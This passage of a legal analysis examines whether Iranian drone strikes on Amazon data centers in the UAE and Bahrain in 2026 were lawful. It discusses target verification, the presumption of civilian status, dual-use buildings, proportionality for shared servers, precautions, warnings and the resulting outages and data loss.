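| The company supplies the US military from sites in Virginia | Company ties | Civilian, because the military work happens in other buildings |
| The building earns large profits for its American owner | Economic value | Civilian, even under the US position, without a traceable link to military operations |

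Alcala and Nasu's argument could change the answer about hardware if the chips were rare. Suppose the attacker has already destroyed the army's own computing center, and this building has the only suitable idle chips in the region. A reasonable attacker might then expect the army to rent them, much as an air force without runways may move to a civilian airport. That expectation is stronger if the army's software has to respond within a fraction of a second, because distant machines would be too slow. If the software only sorts intelligence reports, the army could send the work to another continent, and the attacker would have little reason to expect it to use this building.

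Scarcity also affects the military advantage of an attack. Destroying the last suitable chips would deny the army something it could not quickly replace, but the army would lose almost nothing if similar chips were available in ten other data centers. Since Alcala and Nasu accept that such alternatives can remove the advantage, the spare capacity of an ordinary cloud company will seldom be a lawful target even under their reasoning.

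The building can become a civilian object again before anyone uses the chips. If the army cancels its reservation, or the company refuses to serve it and the army goes elsewhere, there is no longer evidence of intended military use. An attacker who learned of the reservation days earlier would need to know whether it was still in force when the drone was launched.

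## Attacking under doubt about what a data center does

An attacker will seldom know for certain what runs inside a data center. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, but it does not require certainty. If doubt remains, the prevailing view is that they must treat the building as civilian. Lawyers disagree about how widely this second rule applies and how much doubt triggers it.

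### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and customary law both require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a commander need not wait for information that nobody could obtain. According to the *Expert Q&A* in Just Security, armed forces usually have analysts compare satellite images, intercepted signals, informants' reports and public sources, and lawyers review the result. Approving a target at that stage does not yet authorize an attack, because the duty to verify continues while the attack is carried out.

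Since a data center does not move, an attack on one is normally planned hours or days ahead, which leaves time to check what it is used for. But the usual methods work badly on data centers. A week of surveillance can identify a barracks because soldiers come and go, but an army that rents servers may never send a soldier to the site. Aerial images can't distinguish a building that stores bank records from one that stores drone video. Intercepted traffic could show that a military network exchanges data with Amazon, but it would more often identify a region than a building. The best evidence would probably come from someone with access to the provider's customer records.

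### The presumption of civilian status

Article 52(3) of the Protocol covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action must presume that it is not. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, both of West Point, note in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that this presumption is fairly narrow. It applies to doubt about an object's present use, but not about its location or purpose. They also think it excludes objects that do not normally serve civilians alone, such as communication facilities.

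An attacker could argue that a data center is a communication facility and so falls outside the presumption in Article 52(3). The argument is weak for Amazon's Gulf sites, because the treaty refers to what an object is normally for, and those sites sold computing to banks, shops and ministries. It would be much stronger for a site that Amazon reserves for the Pentagon. The dispute may not matter much, though. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) call it self-evident that doubt can also rule out an attack on objects that the article does not cover. Even without a presumption, an attacker needs some basis for calling a building a military objective.

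The Protocol does not bind Iran, so the presumption applies to Iranian strikes only if it is also customary law. Nasu and Watts call that question unsettled. The ICRC left the presumption out of the rules in its customary law study and expressed sympathy for it only in the commentary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepts the presumption for people but records that its experts could not agree about objects. The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* does not use the word "presumption" and instead requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that a normally civilian object has become a military objective.

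The United States used to be the most prominent opponent of this presumption. From 2015 the Defense Department told its lawyers that customary law contained no such rule. It thought the presumption would demand more certainty than war allows, and feared that defenders would exploit it by mixing their forces with civilians. In July 2023 the department reversed its position and said that commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The same revision added a section on verifying targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Klonowska and Schmitt still quoted the 2023 wording in March 2026.

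Nasu and Watts criticize the new text for going further than the Protocol by making the presumption a starting point for every attack, not only in cases of doubt. Another *2023 DOD Manual Revision* post on Articles of War objects that the department does not explain how much information is enough to overcome the presumption. In a footnote to the manual, the department says only that commanders are not bound by the complex rules of evidence used in legal proceedings.

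The American reversal strengthens the case that the presumption is customary law, but one state's manual cannot prove it, so Iran could still deny that the presumption binds it. Iran would gain little from this, because even the 2015 version of the manual prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about an object's status. Schmitt and Schauss found no opposition to that minimum standard.

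### How certain an attacker must be

The leading court decisions come from the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. In 2003 the trial judges interpreted the rule on doubtful objects to mean that an attacker may not strike such an object unless it is reasonable to believe, from the attacker's position and with the attacker's information, that the object is contributing to military action. Writing in Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt cite the appeal judgment for the point that an attack launched without sufficient certainty is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Neither judgment states the required certainty as a percentage.

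States and experts use several other tests for how much doubt should prevent an attack. The British military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Air and Missile Warfare experts thought that reasonable doubt would prevent an attack but lesser doubt would not. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, would require something like probable cause, a standard from US law on police searches, for attacks on objects that civilians normally use.

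Schmitt and Schauss reject a fixed threshold. They argue that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law tolerates, and the greater the harm if the attacker is wrong, the less it tolerates. They express this as an inequality:

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

The left side of the formula is the military value of the attacker's intended result, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. That probability depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon will destroy it, and whether destroying it will have the desired effect on the enemy. The right side is the value of what civilians would lose if the target turned out to be civilian, multiplied by the probability of that loss. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula to calculate an answer, since nobody can put exact numbers on these values and probabilities. Invented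 numbers can still help show how the formula works.

Suppose the harm of wrongly destroying a data center is 60 units. Suppose also that a drone would do the same damage whether or not the attacker was right about the building, and that destroying the right building would certainly bring the desired effect. The attack then satisfies the formula only if the attacker's certainty exceeds the figure in the last column.

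| What the attacker believes runs in the building | Value of stopping it | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting software with no copy elsewhere | 50 | 55% |
| The same software, with a working copy in another zone | 10 | 86% |
| Software directing a major attack already under way | 600 | 9% |

The second row shows why a cloud's design matters even at this stage. Schmitt and Schauss note that disrupting an enemy's communications is worth less when backup systems are available. An attacker therefore needs more certainty when a backup exists, apart from any effect the backup has on the building's status. An attacker who can't tell whether there is a backup would have to allow for one too.

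The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which would permit an attack on a building that is ten times more likely to be civilian than military. Schmitt and Schauss exclude pure speculation, but they also accept that a valuable enough target may justify a significant risk of misidentification. The problem is worse in cloud regions. If an attacker knows only that the software runs in one of three buildings, each has a one-in-three chance of being the right one. The formula would then allow a strike on any of them once the value of stopping the software was more than twice the harm of a mistake. The same reasoning would cover the other two, so the attacker could destroy two civilian buildings to hit one military objective.

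The legal scholar Adil Haque avoids this result for attacks on people by requiring a minimum level of certainty. The attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence to the contrary. The required certainty varies with the stakes only above that minimum. Applied to buildings, his approach fits the presumption of civilian status better than an unrestricted sliding scale does. It is also consistent with the rule that an attacker must identify a particular object.

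### What Iran knew

According to the state media account, Iran struck "to identify the role" of Amazon's centers in supporting its enemies. Taken literally, that is an admission that the strikes were illegal. Klonowska and Schmitt write that an attacker has to distinguish civilian objects from military objectives before the attack and cannot use the attack to find out. Under any of the tests above, an attacker who bombs a building to find out what it does has no grounds for treating it as a military objective.

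The verb may come from translation, however, and Klonowska and Schmitt themselves think Iran more likely attacked because the United States or another enemy might have been using the buildings. The softer version in The Intercept, that Iran wanted to highlight the centers' role, does not help Iran much, because drawing attention to a company's military work is not a military advantage and Iran would still need evidence to claim it knew about that work.

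The legal assessment therefore depends on what information Iranian commanders had when they chose the targets, and that is not public. The first strike came a day after the war began, but Iran could have studied the sites for months beforehand. If its intelligence services had learned from a reliable source that an enemy force was running operations from one of the buildings, the strike on that building could have been lawful. Press reports about Amazon's Pentagon work and the military use of Claude would not have been enough, because they did not identify a building in the UAE.

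Last-minute checks are also difficult with a drone. A Shahed 136 normally flies to coordinates that its operators set before launch, so they may be unable to react to new information once it is in the air.

### Whether secrecy helps the attacker

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to providers, and that this "complicates the attacker's legal obligations considerably". An attacker could try to use this difficulty as an excuse, arguing that a modest degree of certainty should be enough if nobody can find out what a data center does. The argument would draw on the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, in which the ICRC wrote that the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty that attackers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

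The argument is right that an attacker does not violate the duty to verify by failing to obtain records that were out of reach. But the attacker is then still in doubt about what the data center does, and the presumption requires the attacker to treat it as civilian. Secrecy therefore makes the attack harder to justify.

The ICRC's other factors support the same conclusion for the Amazon sites. They include urgency and the harm that a wrong decision could do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people and objects. A soldier who sees an armed figure approaching may have seconds to decide and may die by waiting. Iranian planners faced no such danger from a building in the UAE, unless they had reason to think it was helping to direct attacks at that moment, which they would have needed to verify.

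The strongest objection to presuming civilian status is that it rewards armies for hiding among civilians. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who contributed to drafts of the American manual, complained that the presumption "shifts the burden entirely onto a force engaged in offensive operations". An army that secretly runs its targeting software on a commercial cloud does gain some protection, and it puts the bank customers using the same data center at risk. Yet dropping the presumption would mostly hurt those customers, who did not choose to share a data center with an army and may not know that they do. It would also expose every data center that has no military customer, because it is just as hard to tell from outside what those buildings do.

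### The near miss in Bahrain

A drone damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain on 2 March. The attack raises the same questions of verification and doubt as in the UAE only if the drone's operators were aiming at the data center. If they were aiming at a nearby military objective, they had no duty to establish that the data center was also a military objective, but they would have had to count the expected damage to it as civilian harm.

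Only expected harm counts. Schmitt and Schauss report that the Protocol's drafters chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", and the chosen wording seems to require a greater likelihood of harm. The ICRC's commentary lists factors in the danger to civilians, including their distance from the target, the weapon's accuracy, its operators' skill and the weather. Damage to the data center was foreseeable if the real target was next door and the drones often landed a street away. It may not have been foreseeable if the target was a kilometer off and the drone went astray because of a fault or air defense fire.

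The operators may also have been aiming at another civilian building, which would make the strike an unlawful attack on that building, or at no particular target, which would make it indiscriminate. Article 51(4) of the Protocol, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, defines indiscriminate attacks to include those "not directed at a specific military objective".

Moffet and Travers treat the Bahrain damage together with the two UAE strikes and do not discuss what the drone was aimed at. Its target is uncertain, which is a reason to be cautious about any verdict that covers all three sites.

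### When an unlawful strike is a war crime

A state can violate the law of armed conflict without anyone having committed a war crime, because a crime requires an individual with a guilty state of mind. The state is still responsible for the violation and may owe compensation. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the crimes that the court can try in wars between states include intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

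Failing to verify a target is not on the list. A commander who carelessly but honestly believed that an Amazon building was running American targeting software would have made a mistake of fact. Under the statute, such a mistake excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent. Iran could still be responsible as a state for attacking a civilian object without adequate checks.

A commander might instead bomb a data center on a guess and later find that an enemy army had been using it. The commander would have ignored the duty to verify, but would not have committed the crime of attacking a civilian object, because the building was not one.

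Recklessness lies between an honest mistake and a deliberate crime. In the Galić case, the trial judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians does so willfully, while mere negligence is not enough. A commander who really did bomb a data center to find out what it was for would look reckless. Recklessness might satisfy the Galić standard if a court extended it from attacks on civilians to attacks on civilian buildings. It is less clear that recklessness would satisfy the Rome Statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge.

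### What scholars concluded

Moffet and Travers judge the Iranian strikes most harshly, calling them "likely war crimes of attacking a civilian population". Vincent Boulanin, who directs the AI governance program at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. Klonowska and Schmitt write in Just Security that even if the centers were military objectives, it is "impossible to render a definitive judgment" because too little is public about the harm and the precautions.

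Boulanin's position is closer to Klonowska and Schmitt's in Just Security than their conclusions suggest, because he is estimating a probability while they are declining to claim certainty. His estimate is the better guide to the status of the two UAE sites. No military user is publicly known, the Pentagon's location rule makes an American one less likely, and the presumption favors civilian status. Evidence of a military workload in either building would change that assessment.

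Moffet and Travers do not provide enough support for the charge of war crimes. They do not discuss what Iranian commanders knew or intended, although a violation is a war crime only if committed with intent. Their wording also fits attacks on people better than attacks on buildings, and the Rome Statute treats the two as separate crimes. They decline to reach the same conclusion about American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran because there is too little information. Information about the Amazon sites was also scarce, although Iran's statements gave them slightly more evidence.

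A prosecutor could use the IRGC's claims to help show that it struck Amazon on purpose, which is part of the crime. The claims do not show that the IRGC knew the buildings were civilian, because it consistently described Amazon as serving the enemy's military or intelligence services. A prosecutor would have to prove that the people responsible did not believe that description.

### Which courts could hear a case

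The ICC has no automatic jurisdiction over the strikes. Iran, the UAE and Bahrain all signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but have not ratified it, so none is a party. The court can normally act only if the crime took place on the territory of a state party or the suspect is a citizen of one.

The UAE or Bahrain could change this without joining the court. Article 12(3) of the statute lets a non-member state accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, as Ukraine did years before it joined. The declaration could apply retroactively from March 2026 and would cover Iranian suspects, because the damage occurred on the territory of the state making it. It would also cover crimes by Emirati, Bahraini or American forces there, which gives both governments a reason to hesitate, particularly as their American ally has sanctioned the court's officials.

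The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the ICC, but any permanent member can veto it. Russia and China abstained when the Council condemned Iran's attacks in March, and in 2014 they vetoed a referral of Syria, so a referral of Iran is unlikely.

Boulanin told Desmarais that the UAE could mount a legal case because it is so hard to know what military activity, if any, the centers supported, but he did not name a court. (The article calls the strikes American, evidently by mistake.) The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent, and none of the three states has given it general consent to hear disputes about the conduct of war. Iran and the UAE could agree to set up a claims commission, as Eritrea and Ethiopia did in their peace agreement of 2000. The commission could award compensation without finding any individual guilty.

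National courts have the clearest jurisdiction over individuals. The UAE and Bahrain can prosecute crimes on their own soil, and some other states, including Germany, allow their courts to try war crimes committed abroad. The suspects are presumably in Iran, which is very unlikely to hand them over.

To convict someone of attacking a civilian object, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the building was civilian when the drone hit it. The evidence needed to prove this has been missing since March. Amazon and the host government would probably have to disclose who was using the servers, including any customers they would prefer to keep secret.

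## Buildings that serve military and civilian customers at once

If new evidence showed that an enemy army had been running important workloads in one of the Amazon buildings, and that destroying the building would have given Iran a definite military advantage, the building would count as a military objective, even though banks and ministries also used it. A strike would still have had to comply with the rules on proportionality and precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker applying those rules must count damage to the banks' servers as civilian harm.

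### Why the whole building becomes a target

Writers often call a building like this a dual-use object. The term describes what the building does but has no legal effect, because every object is legally either a military objective or civilian. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in the Yale Law Journal that attacks on dual-use objects over several decades have blurred the line between the two and put civilians at great risk.

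A building's importance to civilians also does not prevent it from being a military objective, even if it is a data center that keeps a country's hospitals running. Schmitt writes in his July article for Just Security that words such as "critical" and "essential" do not affect how the law classifies an object. Civilian importance matters after classification, when the attacker weighs the expected harm and looks for ways to reduce it.

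Most lawyers define an object by its physical structure, so they consider an entire building a military objective when one part of it has a military use. In Schmitt's example, an army keeps equipment in one area of a large warehouse, and most lawyers would treat the whole warehouse as the target.

The attacker still has to judge separate buildings one by one. Schmitt writes in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021) that two adjacent buildings generally remain separate objects even if a tunnel or covered walkway joins them. By the same reasoning, if one data center is a target, a cable duct linking it to a second would not make the second a target too. A building also does not become a military objective merely because soldiers are inside. They have to be using the building itself, so an officer touring a server hall would not change its status.

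### Two views of the civilian servers

If part of an indivisible object is a military objective, the United States and Israel treat the whole object as one, and in their view an attacker does not have to count the loss of its civilian parts. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives", as Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights notes in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026). Israel took the same position after it destroyed the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza in 2021. The 12-story building contained apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas was using several floors, which in its view made the whole tower a military objective and excluded the civilian offices from the proportionality assessment.

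The main argument for this view is that the proportionality rule requires an attacker to count "damage to civilian objects", and a building that is a military objective is not a civilian object. Schmitt also argues in Articles of War that counting damage to the civilian parts would encourage armies to move into large, busy buildings, because the expected civilian damage could then make an attack unlawful.

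The ICRC agrees that the whole building is a military objective but would still count the harm to its civilian parts and uses. In a report on an expert meeting about proportionality, it warns that otherwise a fairly minor military use could remove a much larger civilian part from the attacker's calculation. Most of the experts agreed, and many thought the point uncontroversial. Their examples included a school where soldiers sleep and store weapons while children still attend classes, and a radio tower that carries both military and civilian communications.

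The experts who held this view also said that only destroying the part in military use provides a relevant military advantage. An attacker who destroys an army's servers and a bank's servers together therefore cannot count the bank's collapse as part of that advantage.

The court decision that the ICRC cites gives its view only limited support. In 2013, trial judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the Old Bridge in Mostar, Bosnia, was a military objective but that destroying it was disproportionate, partly because it cut residents off from food and medical supplies. Schmitt answers that the army used the entire bridge, so the judges were weighing the effects on people who could no longer cross, not damage to a civilian part of the bridge. In 2017, the appeal judges did not decide whether the attack was disproportionate.

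The two sides also read the same military manuals differently. The ICRC quotes American targeting doctrine from 2013, which requires an attacker to balance the "legitimate civilian need" that an object serves against the military benefits. Schmitt thinks such passages refer only to indirect harm to people and to other objects. The wording is broader, since civilians can need a telephone network even if its failure would kill no one. American practice therefore supports Schmitt less clearly than he suggests. The ICRC also lists a 2014 article that Schmitt co-wrote among the works supporting its view.

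Some governments that favor the whole-object view soften it in practice. Schmitt reports that Denmark's 2020 manual treats an effectively indivisible object as entirely military, but directs Danish forces to count the civilian share when it has "particular and direct importance to protected persons". Israeli military lawyers told him their forces try to spare the civilian parts of a building and sometimes cancel an attack. Both countries regard this restraint as policy, so it is weak evidence of a legal duty.

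The ICRC's view serves the purpose of the proportionality rule better, but the whole-object view has a stronger basis in the text, and several states openly support it. It would be hard to prove that customary law obliged Iran to follow the ICRC's view. An Iranian lawyer defending a strike on a shared data center could cite the United States and Israel.

### A hall of 10,000 servers

A hypothetical data center has one hall of 10,000 servers. An army uses 200 of them to process intelligence, and banks and hospitals use the other 9,800. An attacker expects a drone to start a fire that destroys all the servers. A few technicians are on duty, and there is a shop next door.

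| Expected result of the strike | Whole-object view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the 200 military servers | Military advantage | Military advantage |
| Loss of the 9,800 civilian servers | Does not count | Civilian harm |
| Death or injury of technicians | Civilian harm | Civilian harm |
| Damage to the shop | Civilian harm | Civilian harm |
| Foreseeable deaths when hospital systems fail | Civilian harm | Civilian harm |

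If each server cost $10,000, an attacker following the ICRC's view would have to consider the loss of $98 million in civilian equipment, while under the whole-object view the figure would be zero. Price is only a rough guide to the harm, because an object's use also matters. Schmitt accepts that use can affect the weight given to damage that counts, so on the ICRC's view a server that runs an intensive care unit should weigh more than an identical one that stores advertisements.

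The technicians count in the proportionality assessment under both views. The Pentagon's original 2015 manual, however, stated that harm to workers in places such as munitions factories would not prohibit an attack under the proportionality rule. The ICRC notes that the Pentagon changed this in December 2016. The manual now requires attackers to consider such workers unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

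Under the ICRC's view, the attacker has to compare the civilian harm with the value of stopping the army's work, so the fact that civilians use 98 percent of the hall does not decide whether the strike is lawful. If the army is using its 200 servers to direct a major offensive and has no replacement, destroying them might justify a very large loss of civilian equipment. If the servers hold files that the army can open from another building a minute later, the advantage is so small that losing 9,800 civilian servers would probably be excessive. On the whole-object view, a strike in the second case could still be lawful if it offered some definite advantage and the expected harm to people and neighboring property was low.

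The Israeli version of the whole-object view might give a different result for data centers. Schmitt writes that Israel counts damage to civilian objects inside a military building, such as furniture. One expert at the ICRC meeting would also have counted movable civilian property that was not an integral part of the building. The result for the 9,800 servers therefore depends on whether they are more like furniture or like an integral part of the building, such as its walls.

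In their Just Security analysis, Klonowska and Schmitt treat the servers as part of the military objective because they are "likely affixed to the building and networked". This is debatable because technicians can remove a server, unlike a wall, and install it elsewhere. However, a running server depends on the building's power, cooling and cables. If lawyers classed servers as movable property, an attacker following Israel's approach would have to count all 9,800 servers, and the two views would give almost the same answer.

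A commander who ignores the civilian servers and destroys the whole hall for a trivial military gain might also face a charge of deliberately attacking civilian objects. Lattimer points out in Articles of War that judges may treat an apparently disproportionate attack as evidence that civilians were the real target. The appeal judges in the Galić case accepted that inference.

### When customers share a server

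In the example, each server is used by either the army or civilians. But cloud companies often divide one server among several customers by running virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. The software keeps the customers separate, but a fire that destroys the server destroys all of their virtual machines. The Pentagon's rules allow some of its less sensitive data to share hardware with other customers' data in this way.

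Suppose each of the 10,000 servers can run eight virtual machines, all are in use, and the army rents 1,600 of them. The company could run the army's machines together on 200 servers or put one on each of 1,600 servers.

| | Army's machines together | Army's machines spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with any military workload | 200 | 1,600 |
| Servers with only civilian workloads | 9,800 | 8,400 |
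| Civilian computing, measured in full servers | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The army does the same amount of work in both cases, but the number of purely civilian servers falls by 1,400. Klonowska and Schmitt say the ICRC's approach covers servers that the attacker could identify as "solely dedicated to civilian use". A narrow reading of that description would leave out the civilian work on the 1,600 shared servers. The ICRC would count the effect on an object's simultaneous civilian use, as with a bridge that soldiers and farmers both cross. The ICRC's wording keeps the total at 9,800 and fits cloud computing better, because the civilian loss does not depend on how the company's software allocated the machines that morning.

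An attacker would seldom know how military and civilian workloads are distributed within a data center because, as Buzatu notes, outsiders can hardly follow what a particular site is processing. The attacker would still have to estimate the civilian harm, since the proportionality rule concerns expected harm. A planner who knows that a building serves banks and hospitals can expect a strike to destroy many of their servers, even without knowing which racks they are in.

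### Whether such a strike is indiscriminate

Moffet and Travers argue that attacking the Amazon sites might have been indiscriminate even if American or Israeli forces had been using them. They rely on Rule 112 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. In their account, a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center is unlawful if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon against the military servers. They add that a physical strike cannot hit only the military servers unless those are housed separately from civilian ones.

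The rule comes from the ban on area bombing in Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol, under which an attacker may not treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one target. The first edition of the *Tallinn Manual* applies the idea to two military servers in a large, mainly civilian data center. An attacker may not overheat the whole data center by shutting down its cooling if it is technically possible to cut off cooling only to the clusters that contain those servers.

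This example helps Moffet and Travers less than they suggest, because the prohibition applies only if the attacker has a narrower option. If a drone cannot pick out the military servers and the attacker has no other workable means, the prohibition does not apply. Their point that physical strikes cannot be surgical therefore weakens the comparison with Rule 112. The rule would support them much better if they could show that Iran was able to disable the military servers through a cyber operation.

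The other reply is that the building itself is the target. If military use turns the whole building into one military objective, a drone aimed at it is directed at a specific military objective, as the ban on indiscriminate attacks requires. This reply is correct on the prevailing view of what the object is. The damage to civilian servers may still make the attack disproportionate, at least on the ICRC's view.

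Schmitt's position would partly satisfy Moffet and Travers. He argues in Articles of War that if an attacker can identify and strike only the part of a building in military use, that part alone is the military objective, and destroying the whole building would be indiscriminate. If the attacker cannot identify and strike that part separately, the whole building is the objective. Schmitt knows of no state that has adopted this reading, and critics object that it would impose stricter rules on armies with better weapons.

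Schmitt replies that the law already takes an attacker's abilities into account, such as when deciding which precautions are feasible. That is true of precautions, but it is a weaker reason to make the definition of a military objective depend on the attacker's equipment. In the 10,000-server hall, his reading could make every server a lawful target for a force with crude drones, but only 200 of them for a force with precise missiles. If those 200 were scattered among the civilian servers, precise missiles would make little difference.

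### A cyber operation or a smaller strike

An attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, including in the choice of weapons and tactics. On the whole-object view, the attacker must look for ways to protect the technicians and the shop next door, but not the 9,800 civilian servers. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must try to spare the servers too, provided that doing so does not sacrifice military advantage.

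Klonowska and Schmitt suggest a cyber operation that blocks the army's access to its data or disables specific servers. In the example, that could stop the 200 servers without a fire. But the attacker would first have to break into the cloud company's secured system and find the right machines. This could take months, and the army might restore its service within hours. The law does not require an attacker to choose a cyber operation over a drone that would achieve more if the cyber operation would probably fail or cause only a brief interruption.

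No public evidence shows whether Iran could have hacked Amazon's data centers instead of striking them. An ability to hack some companies would not prove that Iran could reach a particular customer's machines in a particular building. If Iran did have working access, its planners would have needed a good reason to prefer a drone.

A smaller physical strike is possible if the army's servers stand apart from the others. Klonowska and Schmitt write that an attacker able to hit only the area with military servers would have to do so. Suppose the 200 servers are in a room at one end of the hall, behind a fire wall. A small, accurate weapon might destroy that room and leave most of the hall intact, which would not be possible if the servers were scattered across fifty rows. Even with a separate room, the attacker would have to consider smoke and firefighting water, which can ruin equipment that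 the blast did not touch.

Another option would be to cut the building's power, which would stop the army's servers and the civilian ones together but might leave nearly all of them undamaged. Schmitt does not regard the loss of a structure's use as damage in itself, so on his reading this would greatly reduce the harm that counts. The ICRC would still count the interruption of civilian use. To keep the power off long enough to matter, the attacker would also have to deal with the building's generators and batteries as well as its grid connection.

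The attacker should also consider different targets. In his July article for Just Security, Schmitt includes alternative targets among the precautions that can achieve the same military effect with less risk. If the army's analysts all work in one headquarters, striking it might stop them from using the data center without harming any banks. The headquarters would be an alternative only if the attacker could reach it and striking it would affect the army in much the same way as striking the data center.

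### Timing and warnings

An attacker can reduce civilian casualties by striking when fewer people are present, but timing does little to limit damage to servers. Schmitt suggests that Ukraine may have struck the Wildberries warehouses in the early morning because fewer civilians would be inside. Data centers run at all hours, usually with small crews, so a strike at night might spare office staff and visitors but not the technicians on shift. The first drone hit Amazon's UAE site at about 4:30 on a Sunday afternoon, during the UAE's weekend. Fewer people may have been there than on a working day, but there is no evidence that Iran chose the time for that reason.

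The law also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Israel used several means to give occupants of the Al-Jalaa Tower an hour's notice that it would strike the building, and they left. The warning did not by itself make the attack lawful, because a warning cannot turn a civilian building into a military objective or remove the duty to consider the remaining harm.

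Iran's published lists were much less useful as warnings. Tasnim published its list on 11 March, after the drones had hit Amazon in the UAE, so the list could not have warned anyone about those strikes. A technician at a listed site would have learned that the building was at some risk, but not whether to leave that day or stay away for a month. A list of about 30 sites that gives no time of attack is closer to a general threat than to a warning.

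The IRGC's threat of 31 March was more like a warning. It named the companies, gave a starting time and told employees and neighbors to leave. Someone at a clearly identified Microsoft or Oracle building could have acted on this. But the warning would have quickly become less useful, because the threat had no end date and depended on future assassinations, and few people can stay away from their homes and jobs indefinitely.

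The threat was not an effective warning of the next day's strike on Amazon's operations in Bahrain, because it did not name Amazon. If the strike hit a Batelco site, as some reports say, the people there had even less reason to think the threat applied to them. An earlier IRGC demand that the United States evacuate all American industries in the region was too broad to be an effective warning either.

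Iran could argue that a warning would have defeated the purpose of the strikes. This argument has some force if the target was software, since an army given an hour's notice might move it to another building before the drone arrived. It has less force if the target was scarce AI chips, because nobody could remove thousands of them in an hour. Iran has not publicly said which it was trying to destroy at the Amazon sites.

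## Weighing civilian harm, including lost data

The proportionality rule matters for the two UAE strikes only if an enemy army was using the buildings in a way that made them military objectives. If the buildings were civilian, Iran had no right to attack them, however little harm it expected.

Much of the known harm is hard to fit into this rule. Apps stopped working and some customers permanently lost files, but there appear to be no confirmed reports of deaths or injuries from the outages. Lawyers disagree about how much lost services and lost data count.

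### Damage and outages

Besides the damage to the buildings, two of the UAE region's three zones were "significantly impaired", Amazon reported early on 3 March, UAE time (Insurance Journal, 2026). The third zone was working normally, but some services there had problems because they depended on the other two. At its worst, the outage affected 109 of Amazon's services in the region, of which Cyber Security News lists 25 as disrupted, 34 as degraded and 50 as impacted. These services are products such as storage and databases, so the figures indicate how much of the platform had problems but don't measure how many people were affected.

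On 2 March Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said its mobile app and contact center were unavailable because of a "region-wide IT disruption". IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that the bank sent customers with urgent business to its branches. That did little to help the many manual workers who depend on their phones to collect wages and send money home. Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic and First Abu Dhabi Bank also had interruptions, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

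The National could not establish whether the damage at Amazon caused the banks' problems. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's notice did not mention Amazon. However, The Stack cites an unnamed source who told Reuters that the outage had affected financial institutions on Amazon's cloud. The outage therefore likely affected some banks, but a link is unproven for any of these four.

The connection is clearer for the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organization, says the attacks disrupted all three, as well as the software provider Snowflake. Some companies recovered quickly. Careem was fully running again by 3 March, and Hubpay and the investment app Sarwa restored their core functions, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. EnterpriseAM, a news site hosted by Amazon in the UAE, told readers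 in *Dubai's data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* that it was down for more than a day before it switched to a backup.

Much less is known about public services. According to The National, Amazon said the damage had impaired services that government entities rely on, but did not name them. SMEX warns that hospitals could lose access to patient records, give patients the wrong medication or miss surgeries, but it cites no case of this happening. The World Health Organization suspended its logistics hub in Dubai during the first week of the war, stranding medical supplies. Moffet and Travers attribute the suspension to closed airspace and sea lanes, so it does not count as harm from the data center strikes.

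### The data that Amazon cannot restore

At the end of April, Amazon suspended billing for its two Gulf regions. It told customers to restore from remote backups whatever they could no longer reach, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

On 15 September Amazon announced that some customer data was permanently lost. According to two notices that Markovic quotes, Amazon could not restore data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one UAE zone, mec1-az2. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and on the systems that all three share, so data stored across several UAE zones may have survived. Customers with a second copy in Europe still had their data.

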